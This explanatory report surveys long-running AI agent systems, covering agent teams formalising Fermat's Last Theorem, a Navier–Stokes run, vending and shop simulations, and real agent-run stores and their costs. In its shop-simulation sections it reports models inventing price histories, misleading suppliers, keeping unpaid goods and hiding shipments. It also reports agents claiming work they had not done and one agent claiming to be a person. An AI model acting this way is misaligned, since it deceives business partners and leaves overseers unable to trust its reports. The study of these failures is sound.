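The agents were much worse at estimating how long things would take. On the morning of day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major component, would take one to three weeks. They finished it that night. On day 10, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to complete a step that another had estimated at "weeks". The step went faster mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

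When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, it had checked each card only against the statements of its children. A member of the team asked whether the theorem was formalised, and an agent replied that an independent recheck was still pending. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A version of Lean's kernel rewritten in a different programming language also accepted the proof.

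These extra checks were worth having. On 9 September, five days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof of the same theorem, and Lean displayed the proof as checked. The proof exploited a since-patched bug in all stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1. There is no sign that Claude's proof depends on such a bug, but a system that relied on one checker for years would be exposed to every fault in it.

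### What people did, and Buzzard's verdict

The only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. During the run they offered encouragement and occasional priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Their most important contribution was probably their earlier decision to abandon the failed attempts and choose the new platform. An agent working alone would have had to notice that its way of working was failing and replace it.

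The agents also followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one. They had to fill enormous gaps in the existing Lean library, but they didn't have to discover the proof itself.

According to The Next Web, Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. He inspected about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and judged it extremely unlikely that the agents had used a hack to finish. He thinks the result adds nothing mathematically, since he was already 99.9% sure that Wiles was right, but he is impressed that agents formalised thousands of pages of literature in eleven days. His own funding was £1 million over five years, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. At Fable 5.1's list price, the output tokens would cost $300,000, excluding input tokens.

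Buzzard also told Anthropic that such proofs are now robust enough to build on, which may be true of the theorems, but the files are fragile. In its own assessment, which Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude reported that an update from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files and 19% needed individual repair. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

A much smaller run suggests that the method doesn't need a company's resources. Anthropic researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes using Prove2Me.

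### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had found one. OpenAI says they reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

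People steered this run more than the Fermat run. They moved agents over from other problems, gave them a solution to a related problem as a starting point, and switched them to a newer model partway through. They had separate groups of agents try different approaches, used software to collect the best ideas from each, and put them in new prompts. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance.

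The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If all 10,000 agents had done equal work and run the whole time, each would have written 13 million tokens, at 41 a second, and sent a message every 20 minutes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

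It is unclear how much the large number of agents helped. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes perhaps less than 10% of the success to the multi-agent design, and more to the model's own ability and its capacity to work on a problem for a long time. OpenAI hasn't run the systematic comparisons that would settle this because they cost too much.

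The proof passed Lean's check, but mathematicians are still working out what OpenAI has proved. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The solution relies on an external force on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a controversial loophole.

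In a separate paper of 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claim a singularity without any external force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the paper's Lean statement matches the real problem. Lean can run without supervision, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem it has checked is the intended one.

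### A compiler and a browser

Software rarely has a verifier as strict as Lean. The runs with published methods used tests or other agents instead.

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described one such run in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Over two weeks, 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines, which turns C programs into machine instructions. Each agent ran in a restart loop much like the Ralph loop, and together they ran nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents claimed tasks by writing small lock files to avoid duplicating work. One agent made a fatal error when it accidentally shut down the program running its own loop.

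The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini built the tests and changed them when he saw the agents struggle. Compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for faults in a different part. The resulting compiler could build a working Linux kernel and passed about 99% of a demanding set of tests, but it still relied on GCC for some steps and produced slow code. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke code that had worked, so another two weeks might have added little.

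Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reports that agents ran for close to a week and wrote a web browser of more than a million lines. In an earlier design, all agents had equal status and coordinated through locks, but 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three. In the later design, planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. The browser could display simple pages, though outsiders had trouble building the first published version and pointed out that it used existing components. Cursor says the system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision.

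### One agent, one long game

The public Pokémon runs are closer to the idea of a single long-lived agent. A model plays an old Game Boy game by choosing button presses, and has to find its way, win battles and remember what it has done. The game serves as a partial verifier, because badges and the final victory clearly mark progress, but it gives no signal when the player has wandered into the wrong cave.

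Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes an independent developer's run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* after 813 hours, during which the developer kept improving the harness. A second run with a fixed harness took 406.5 hours, or about 17 days. The harness read information from the game's memory, kept a map of explored areas, and provided specialised helpers for route finding and puzzles.

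The agent often got stuck. It once spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later version of the game, because the false goal had entered its notes and summaries. The report also observes that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This began when most of the model's million-token window was still empty, and a larger window would have given the agent more history to repeat.

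Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a simpler harness on its public stream in early 2025, spent more than three days in one early cave and never finished *Pokémon Red*. OpenAI's o3 completed the game in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470, with a harness that also supplied maps and game data. Better models get stuck less, but comparisons between companies mean little because the models had different help on each stream.

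### Why many short lives don't add up to a long one

The table compares five of these runs. For the two mathematical runs and the compiler, total agent time is output tokens divided by an assumed 50 tokens per second, so it is only a rough estimate.

| Run | Elapsed time | Total agent time | Context resets | Verifier | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | 11 days | 3.8 years | No count published; output equals 6,000 full windows | Lean, at every step | Goal, priorities, choice of platform |
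| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 82 years | No count published; output equals 130,000 full windows | Lean, for the final proof | New prompts, shared ideas, model change |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 32 days | Nearly 2,000 sessions | Tests and GCC | Tests written and revised |
| Browser | About a week | Years, with hundreds of agents | A fresh start each cycle | Mainly a judge agent | Goal and design of the agent team |
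| Pokémon, second Gemini run | 17 days | 17 days | Regular summaries | Progress in the game | Harness built beforehand |

The Navier–Stokes agents may have accumulated 82 years of work in total, but none ran for more than 88 hours. If their behaviour tended to go wrong after 100 hours, we could not have seen it in that run. The Pokémon run used far less computing, but it is better evidence of what happens to one agent's plans after two weeks.

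Failures also do less damage when agents work in parallel. Suppose the Fermat project had consisted of 29,511 tasks of about an hour each, and 10% of attempts had failed. With a checker to catch the failures, the agents would have needed only about 32,800 attempts. If one agent had to do the same tasks in sequence and couldn't recover from a failure, its chance of finishing would be less than one in a trillion, even if it failed only once in 1,000 tasks.

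A long run doesn't seem to need any single agent to last, provided the system does, and the Fermat run is good evidence for this. Agents with limited windows kept a very large project coherent for eleven days because the graph held its state and the kernel protected the graph from false proofs. But most jobs have no equivalent of the kernel. If a shop records "customers don't buy fish" on a card, no program can check that claim the way Lean checks a lemma.

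A completed task also doesn't show how much longer the system could have run. A system that lasts 16 days on average before a fatal failure has an even chance of finishing an eleven-day job, but only about one chance in ten billion of lasting a year. We also hear mostly about the runs that worked, though the failed attempts at Fermat are a useful exception.

If the project had continued at the same pace for a year, the agents would have written about 430 million lines, and a full build would have taken around eight days on the same machine. They could have avoided many full builds because Prove2Me compiles cards separately, but someone would eventually have had to clean up the duplicates.

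When the Fermat agents proved the last open statement, the platform's list of remaining work was empty. They could not have used the graph to decide which theorem to prove next, or whether anybody needed another one. A business never runs out of work in this way, so an agent running one has to keep deciding what is worth doing.

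## Open-ended operation: simulated businesses, shops and agent communities

Running a shop is a convenient test of open-ended work because the task has no set end, but the shop's bank balance still measures performance. Researchers can simulate a year of trading in days or weeks of computing and repeat it with different models. Simulations leave out much of the trouble that real customers, landlords and employees cause, so the few real shops that agents have run are a useful check.

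### Breakdowns over a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and sends a sub-agent to fill the machine. A run can use more than 20 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000, plus whatever it looks up in its notes.

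On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent sent the sub-agent to fill the machine. The goods did not arrive until later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error, which the agent could have resolved by waiting a few hours.

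In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported a continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. o3-mini began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. In one Gemini 2.0 Flash run, the agent gave up but recovered more than 800 messages later, when it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its last attempt to restock.

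Backlund and Petersson checked whether these breakdowns came from a full context window. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token memory was full. The correlation was 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't be the only explanation.

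The correlation is weak evidence, though. It rises to 0.81 across the other eight models when Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose memory took 111 days to fill, is excluded. The comparison also tests whether longer input makes a model worse, rather than whether losing information does. Old messages drop out once the memory is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after that point.

The transcripts are more convincing evidence. In the typical breakdown, the agent had the expected delivery date but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a larger context window would have given it the same date.

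### A year's profit, and how agents earned it

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and scores only the final balance. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The table combines scores from the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with those in Andon Labs' post of 24 September 2026, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

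| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The best models no longer collapse on average, which is a big change since early 2025. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, gives a context limit of 69,000 tokens and an output of 60 to 100 million tokens per run. If these figures are right, the output alone would fill this small window about 900 to 1,400 times. An agent with notes and reminders can evidently stay solvent for a simulated year without having most of that year in context. It is unknown whether a larger window would bring it closer to the estimated $63,000.

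Some of the profit also came from cheating. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier would probably stop delivering or sue, so these balances may overstate what the same behaviour would earn over several years.

### Merchants that stop working

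*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, using real demand data for 98,843 products. The shop holds no stock and buys each item from a wholesaler when a customer orders it. The agent learns about refunds and bad reviews only later. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list 50 products at a time and act twice a day.

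The researchers tested eight models three times each with a minimal harness and three times with Hermes, a harness that adds memory, planning and reusable skills, for 48 runs in total. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, ended with 59,460 yuan on average, 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan averaged by three people who had never run an online shop. A simple program that replaced inactive products with ones from the daily market report made 24,480 yuan, beating six of the 16 combinations of model and harness.

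Many of the agents gradually did less. In their least active 30 days, the human participants still acted at every opportunity, while the agents acted at 11% to 99% of opportunities, depending on the model and harness. One Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of the 523 remaining decision periods. Checking only whether an agent is still running would not detect this kind of inactivity.

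GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal harness acted at nearly every opportunity but still finished with less than a fifth of the human participants' assets. People followed the seasons more closely and moved into more expensive products as their cash grew.

Agents also made repeated decisions based on false beliefs. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that if it removed weak products, their customers would buy the remaining ones, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. On day 282, a Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the run and stopped filling empty slots, with 83 days left. It noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed. A complete record might have prevented the second agent's mistake, but the first agent's mistake was in its reasoning about customers, and it led to every later decision to remove a product.

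Hermes agents ended with 53% more than agents with the minimal harness, averaged across models. That suggests better tools and memory help a lot, but Hermes also let agents run code, so the gain can't be attributed to memory alone.

### When a fixed program does better

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave five newer models a network of 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The machines shared a warehouse, orders took three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The agents could write in a notebook that survived compaction.

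The comparison program sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, restocks each site weekly and tests small price changes. It finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three of its runs, but none of the 12 runs by the other four models did. For a business that has to last for years, an owner might do better to have an agent write and supervise a program like this than decide every order from scratch.

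All five models also earned money more slowly towards the end. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly per day between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Shi and colleagues warn that the simulated conditions changed too, so the decline doesn't prove that the agents got worse.

Some errors recurred, however. On day 163, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when only three were left in the warehouse. It corrected the plan, but submitted the same impossible plan on day 168 and corrected it again.

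*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a similar simulation with up to four online shops, gives its agents a separate permanent memory because text that drops out of the context would otherwise be lost. Its designers also doubt that the size of the context window is the real limit, but they base this on earlier research into long contexts, not on results from the simulation.

### Claude's shop in Anthropic's office

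In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the vending business into Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in March and April 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. It chose products, set prices and talked to customers in the company's chat system. The full history wouldn't have fitted in its context window, so Claudius kept notes, such as its cash balance. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesalers.

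By Anthropic's account, the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it said it would end discounts, then offered them again within days. For a night and a morning, it also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blazer. It returned to normal after concluding that this had been an April Fool's joke.

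In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It now had a customer database and an inventory that showed what each item had cost, and it also sold goods in New York and London. Losing weeks became rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less because it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

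Staff could still talk the agents into things. They interested Claudius in a type of contract for future onion deliveries that US law has banned since 1958, and persuaded it for a while that an employee had been elected its boss. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* manipulated a similar machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted it.

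By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines with over $14,000 in total sales, more than 500 customers and six different models, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The sales total doesn't show whether any machine made a profit.

### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude models, chose the goods, advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and arranged for rubbish collection and a security system.

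After five months, Luna had just over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs had also paid Anthropic about $20,000 to use its models. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the loss at $62,000, but that figure may be the remaining balance. Even without wages and goods, rent ($7,500) and model use cost about $11,500 a month, nearly three times the shop's revenue. It isn't clear which of these costs come out of Luna's account.

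Some of the errors were ordinary shopkeeping mistakes. Luna ordered too many candles in its first weeks, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported. It later charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left nobody to open the shop. It also posted an employee's salary in a chat channel that all staff could read.

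The best-documented error was a memory failure. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened, then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Eventually Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. The policy had apparently been in storage, but Luna had not been prompted to look for it.

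Memory doesn't explain everything, though. In July, another employee announced a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as no issue. A change of model had not made Luna stricter. It used Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal and Claude Fable 5 by July, according to an Andon Labs post that Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* quotes.

People still do a lot of the work. Employees open the shop, stock the shelves, greet customers and watch for thieves. Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employs the staff, evaluates Luna's messages and provides a human contact for the agent. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. The lab has also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. Kaia Rivera, one of the employees, said she has to "boss the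 boss" because Luna forgets things.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona found a coffee supplier, set the prices, hired the staff, managed the accounts and applied for food permits. Baristas make and serve everything. Fortune (2026) reports that in all of the lab's shops and cafés, a lead agent directs sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. Each sub-agent therefore needs information about only part of the business in its context.

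As of May, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* gives the original budget as over $21,000 and says much of it went on setup. With such high initial costs, a month of accounts is too little to show whether the café could become profitable. It was still attracting visitors in June, when Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) was published.

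Mona's purchases showed little understanding of how a kitchen works. In the first weeks, according to Andon Labs' account (quoted in Willison, 2026), it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, and the baristas began displaying the oddest deliveries on a shelf.

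### The AI Village

The AI Village has run since April 2025, longer than either Andon Market or the café, though not around the clock. Sage, a non-profit, gives several agents a computer each, a group chat and a goal, and lets the public watch. Each agent regularly condenses its history into notes that it carries into later sessions.

The Village began with four agents, which worked for about two hours a day and raised around $2,000 for charity in a month. Sage then set new goals, such as running competing online shops and organising an event, which brought 23 people to a San Francisco park. It also lengthened the agents' working day, added newer models and retired others. The Village is therefore a long series of projects chosen by people, with a partly different team of agents each time.

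Some failures recurred. Agents reported work they hadn't done, and while planning the event they relied on a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro often attributed its own misplaced clicks to software faults. In December 2025, agents sent unsolicited emails to strangers. Some of the recipients complained, and Sage told the agents to stop.

Newer models handle their computers better and finish more of what they start. It's hard to tell how much the agents have learned from their time in the Village, because the models and goals changed together. A fair comparison would run a new model on the old goal with and without the Village's accumulated notes.

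### Sorting the failures by cause

The table sorts the main failures by their most likely cause, and gives a judgement about whether unlimited context would remove them.

| Cause | Examples | Would unlimited context remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | The attendance policy; the stock plan that failed twice; the wrong end date | Often, if the model uses what is in its context |
| Poor judgement | Eggs without a stove; cubes sold at a loss; time off that closed the shop | No |
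| Manipulation by people | Free stock for journalists; the supposed new boss | Rarely |
| No physical access | Restocking, opening the door, making coffee | No |
| Drift | The merchant that gave up on day 104; the radio station that repeated its slogan for 84 days | No, and it might make drift worse |

Several cases fit more than one row. The breakdowns in Vending-Bench began with bad judgement about a delivery date, but a person at the machine would have seen that the goods weren't there. Claudius may have brought back its discounts because it forgot its announcement, or because customers kept asking.

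Giving the agent the missing fact and seeing what it does can separate lost information from poor judgement. Luna recommended dismissal once Andon Labs had pointed it towards its policies, so missing information was probably part of the problem. But the prompt also asked whether the employee was a good fit, which is a strong hint. In July, Luna had both the promised and actual arrival times and still saw no issue. Unlimited context would have kept the attendance policy in view, but Luna might still have kept saying "no stress".

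Manipulation could get worse with a longer context. An agent that remembers every conversation might recognise a customer who has lied before, but it would also keep every false claim it had accepted. Project Vend's fixed procedures are a more promising defence, because a program can block sales below cost whatever a customer says.

Drift is the least certain row. In an unlimited context, the Kimi agent's conclusion that its shop was beyond saving would remain and could keep it from selling again. A fresh session given only the accounts and the original goal might have resumed selling. *MerchantBench* didn't test this, but restarting a copy of the agent on day 105 would be an easy way to do so.

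### How much the evidence can bear

The real cases are few and closely connected through Andon Labs, which took part in Project Vend, runs the shop, the café and the radio stations, and built the best-known simulation. There is only one shop and one café, each with its own agent, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the model, the location or luck. An ordinary boutique with the same rent might also have lost money.

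The lab also chooses most of what the public learns. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the company. A marketing motive could lead the lab to make the agents look better than they are, but amusing failures also attract attention, so the bias could go either way. Reporters have at least confirmed some of the weaknesses by talking to staff and visiting the shop.

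Unrecorded help is a bigger problem for judging whether an AI could run without end. If an employee reminds Luna about a delivery, the shop's accounts improve and nobody logs an intervention. A useful experiment would be to record every such reminder for a month, then ask staff to give none the next month. The change in sales, closures and unpaid bills would show how much the reminders had contributed.

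The simulations avoid this problem because nobody can secretly help, and each run is repeated several times. But the runs last a fixed period, and the designers decide how suppliers, customers and machines behave. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that current agents can keep a small business going for months, though usually less well than a person would.

### The longest runs on record

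The longest documented runs by agents that were on duty every day are about five to six months long. Reports on Andon Market cover 1 April to mid-September 2026, and the lab's radio stations ran for five or six months, depending on the source. The AI Village has lasted much longer, but its agents stop every day, and people give them new goals.

Luna relied on stored notes rather than a single context window to run Andon Market for that long, and it switched models at least once. Employees unlocked the door, Andon Labs handled legal matters, and the starting budget covered the losses. If the balance keeps falling by about $8,000 a month, the remaining $60,000 will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. To stay open for the full lease, the shop will then need either many more customers or another payment from Andon Labs.

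## Money, computing, accounts and permission: what running without people would take

Andon Labs can close Andon Market whenever it likes, and the shop depends on the lab for money, model access, its lease and its employment contracts. Any agent that works with no planned end needs a steady supply of the same things.

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it today |
|---|---|
| Computing and electricity | The model provider's data centres, plus a small computer for the harness |
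| Access to a model | The provider, through an account that it can close |
| Money | The owner at first, later perhaps customers |
| Bank account, lease, contracts | A legal person, meaning a human or a company |
| Software upkeep | Whoever renews logins and repairs the harness |
| Hardware repair and other physical work | Employees or contractors |
| Permission to continue | The owner, the provider and the government |

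An agent with money can pay for some of this itself. For a fee, Andon Labs staff have placed orders and restocked machines at the request of the company's vending agents. But an agent can't sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name, and the person or company that does so on its behalf is also liable for what the software does. *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise* cites a case in which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to refund a customer C$650.88 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about its refund policy.

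Software upkeep is less visible. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026), by the developer Dan Holloran, describes a small home computer that starts a Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight of his software projects. Logins failed without any error message, and failed runs showed up as successful. When he made his projects private, they used up a month's allowance of automated testing in 11 days. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who also runs agents, writes that a person still has to renew expired logins, deal with memory limits and notice when a model describes work instead of doing it.

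### A day's bill

Take the agent from the compaction example, which makes 1,000 steps a day and adds 5,000 tokens to its context at each one. Suppose the model writes 1,000 of those tokens. The context grows from 20,000 tokens to 900,000 between compactions, so it averages about 457,500. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives Astra's prices per million tokens as $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. The daily bill then has three parts:

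1. The model reads its whole context at every step, which comes to about 457 million input tokens a day. Without caching, they would cost $3,660.
2. All but about 5 million of these tokens repeat the text of the step before, so the provider can reuse its stored results. With caching, the repeated tokens cost $181 and the new ones $41.
3. The million tokens that the model writes cost $40.

Caching reduces the total from $3,700 to $262 a day. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much in every category, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. The last column of the table shows the cost if the harness compacts at 100,000 tokens instead.

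| Model | No caching | With caching | Caching and a short context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $3,700 | $262 | about $115 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $925 | $65 | about $29 |

The calculation assumes that prices are the same at every context length and that the cache never expires. If the agent waits so long for a reply that the provider deletes the cache, rereading a context of 900,000 tokens with Astra costs $7.20 instead of $0.36.

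With this kind of pricing, unbounded context would make the agent unaffordable. Without compaction, the context would reach 150 million tokens after 30 days. Each step would then cost $60 even at the cached price, so 1,000 steps a day would cost $60,000. A model with a fixed-size state would avoid this cost.

Real bills can be smaller than the one for Astra. The developer agency MadAppGang reports a coding session that ran for 4 days and 17 hours and cost $172.16, or about $37 a day. The report's writer keeps two or three such sessions running and checks on them three or four times a day.

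### Twenty-four hours in charge of an app

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, a group that tests agents with real money, let GPT-5.6 Sol spend a day running the small business behind GutCheck, an iPhone app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. According to the group's report, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had its own computer, an email address, $350 and unlimited tokens. It made 1,129 tool calls and used 320.7 million prompt tokens, or about 284,000 per call. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

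The group reports a loss of $447, but the balance fell only from $350 to $250.50. *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise* points out that the post never explains the difference. Saul spent the $99.50 that left the balance on a campaign that would have paid 50 people to test the app and encouraged them to buy it. The other $347.50 of the loss is probably the cost of the model, since Bottleneck Labs included model use in the losses of its next experiment. Spread over 320.7 million tokens, that is $1.08 per million. Prices in The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models* imply that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens under a promotion. Saul's bill would fit that price if most of the input came from a cache, though the price on the day may have been different.

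Problems with accounts and equipment took up much of Saul's day. It couldn't retrieve the security code of its virtual card, its session with a second card had expired, and it had no login for the bank itself. Persuading the testing company to accept a bank transfer took three hours of emails, and the run ended before the campaign reached any testers. Bot checks kept Saul off several websites, so it asked the founder of a patients' forum to post on its behalf, and he agreed. The web browser then used up the computer's memory, and Saul lost three hours to the restart. Bottleneck Labs found no sign that Saul had noticed the problem.

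The experiment is a poor test of whether an agent could support itself, because the instructions discouraged saving. According to 褚 (2026), in *GPT-5.6当老板*, the agent was told that the company would be closed after 24 hours unless revenue and users grew substantially, and that any unspent money would be worthless. Critics quoted in the article compare this to departments wasting money at year-end to protect their budgets. They also note that it was a single run with no comparison, and that a human founder would rarely raise revenue in a day either.

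### When income covers the bill

An agent can finance itself only if on average it earns more per day than it spends, including on the model, rent, goods, advertising, fees and repairs. If it keeps 25 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for goods and advertising, it has to sell about $1,050 a day to cover Astra's $262, or $260 a day to cover Sol's $65.

It also needs a reserve, because a profitable business can run out of cash in a bad month. If daily results vary at random around a constant average, the chance of ever running out is approximately

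e^(−2 × average daily surplus × reserve / (standard deviation)²)

For example, suppose an agent's daily surplus averages $20, with a standard deviation of $300. With a reserve of $1,000, its chance of ever running out of money is 64%. With $5,000 it is 11%, and with $15,000 about 0.1%. If the average surplus is zero or negative, the agent will eventually run out, whatever its reserve, so a lasting slump or a rise in model prices can bankrupt an agent that looked safe. But an agent can cut its model costs to almost nothing by pausing, while a shop that has to pay rent can't cut its costs so easily.

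No published test comes close to meeting this condition once all costs are counted. In its second experiment, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue. Etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) puts the model costs at $2,833.35, or $135 per agent per day, although almost every agent slept most of the time. The agents spent another $359.80 from their accounts.

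Andon Labs ran a stricter test from 30 November 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports 12 sales totaling $825.91 and a combined loss of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all 15 businesses. Fable 5.2 sold the most, about $44 per business per day. Astra sold nothing but lost the least because it spent little. Three days is too short for a new business to find its customers, so the results are better evidence about a business's first week than about an established firm.

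Established operations may do better. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article about the lab's platform for AI-run companies, says the best models could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office at a profit by late 2025. But that machine had a free location and a building full of interested customers. Andon Market's sales have covered only about a third of its rent and model costs.

### Dependence on a provider

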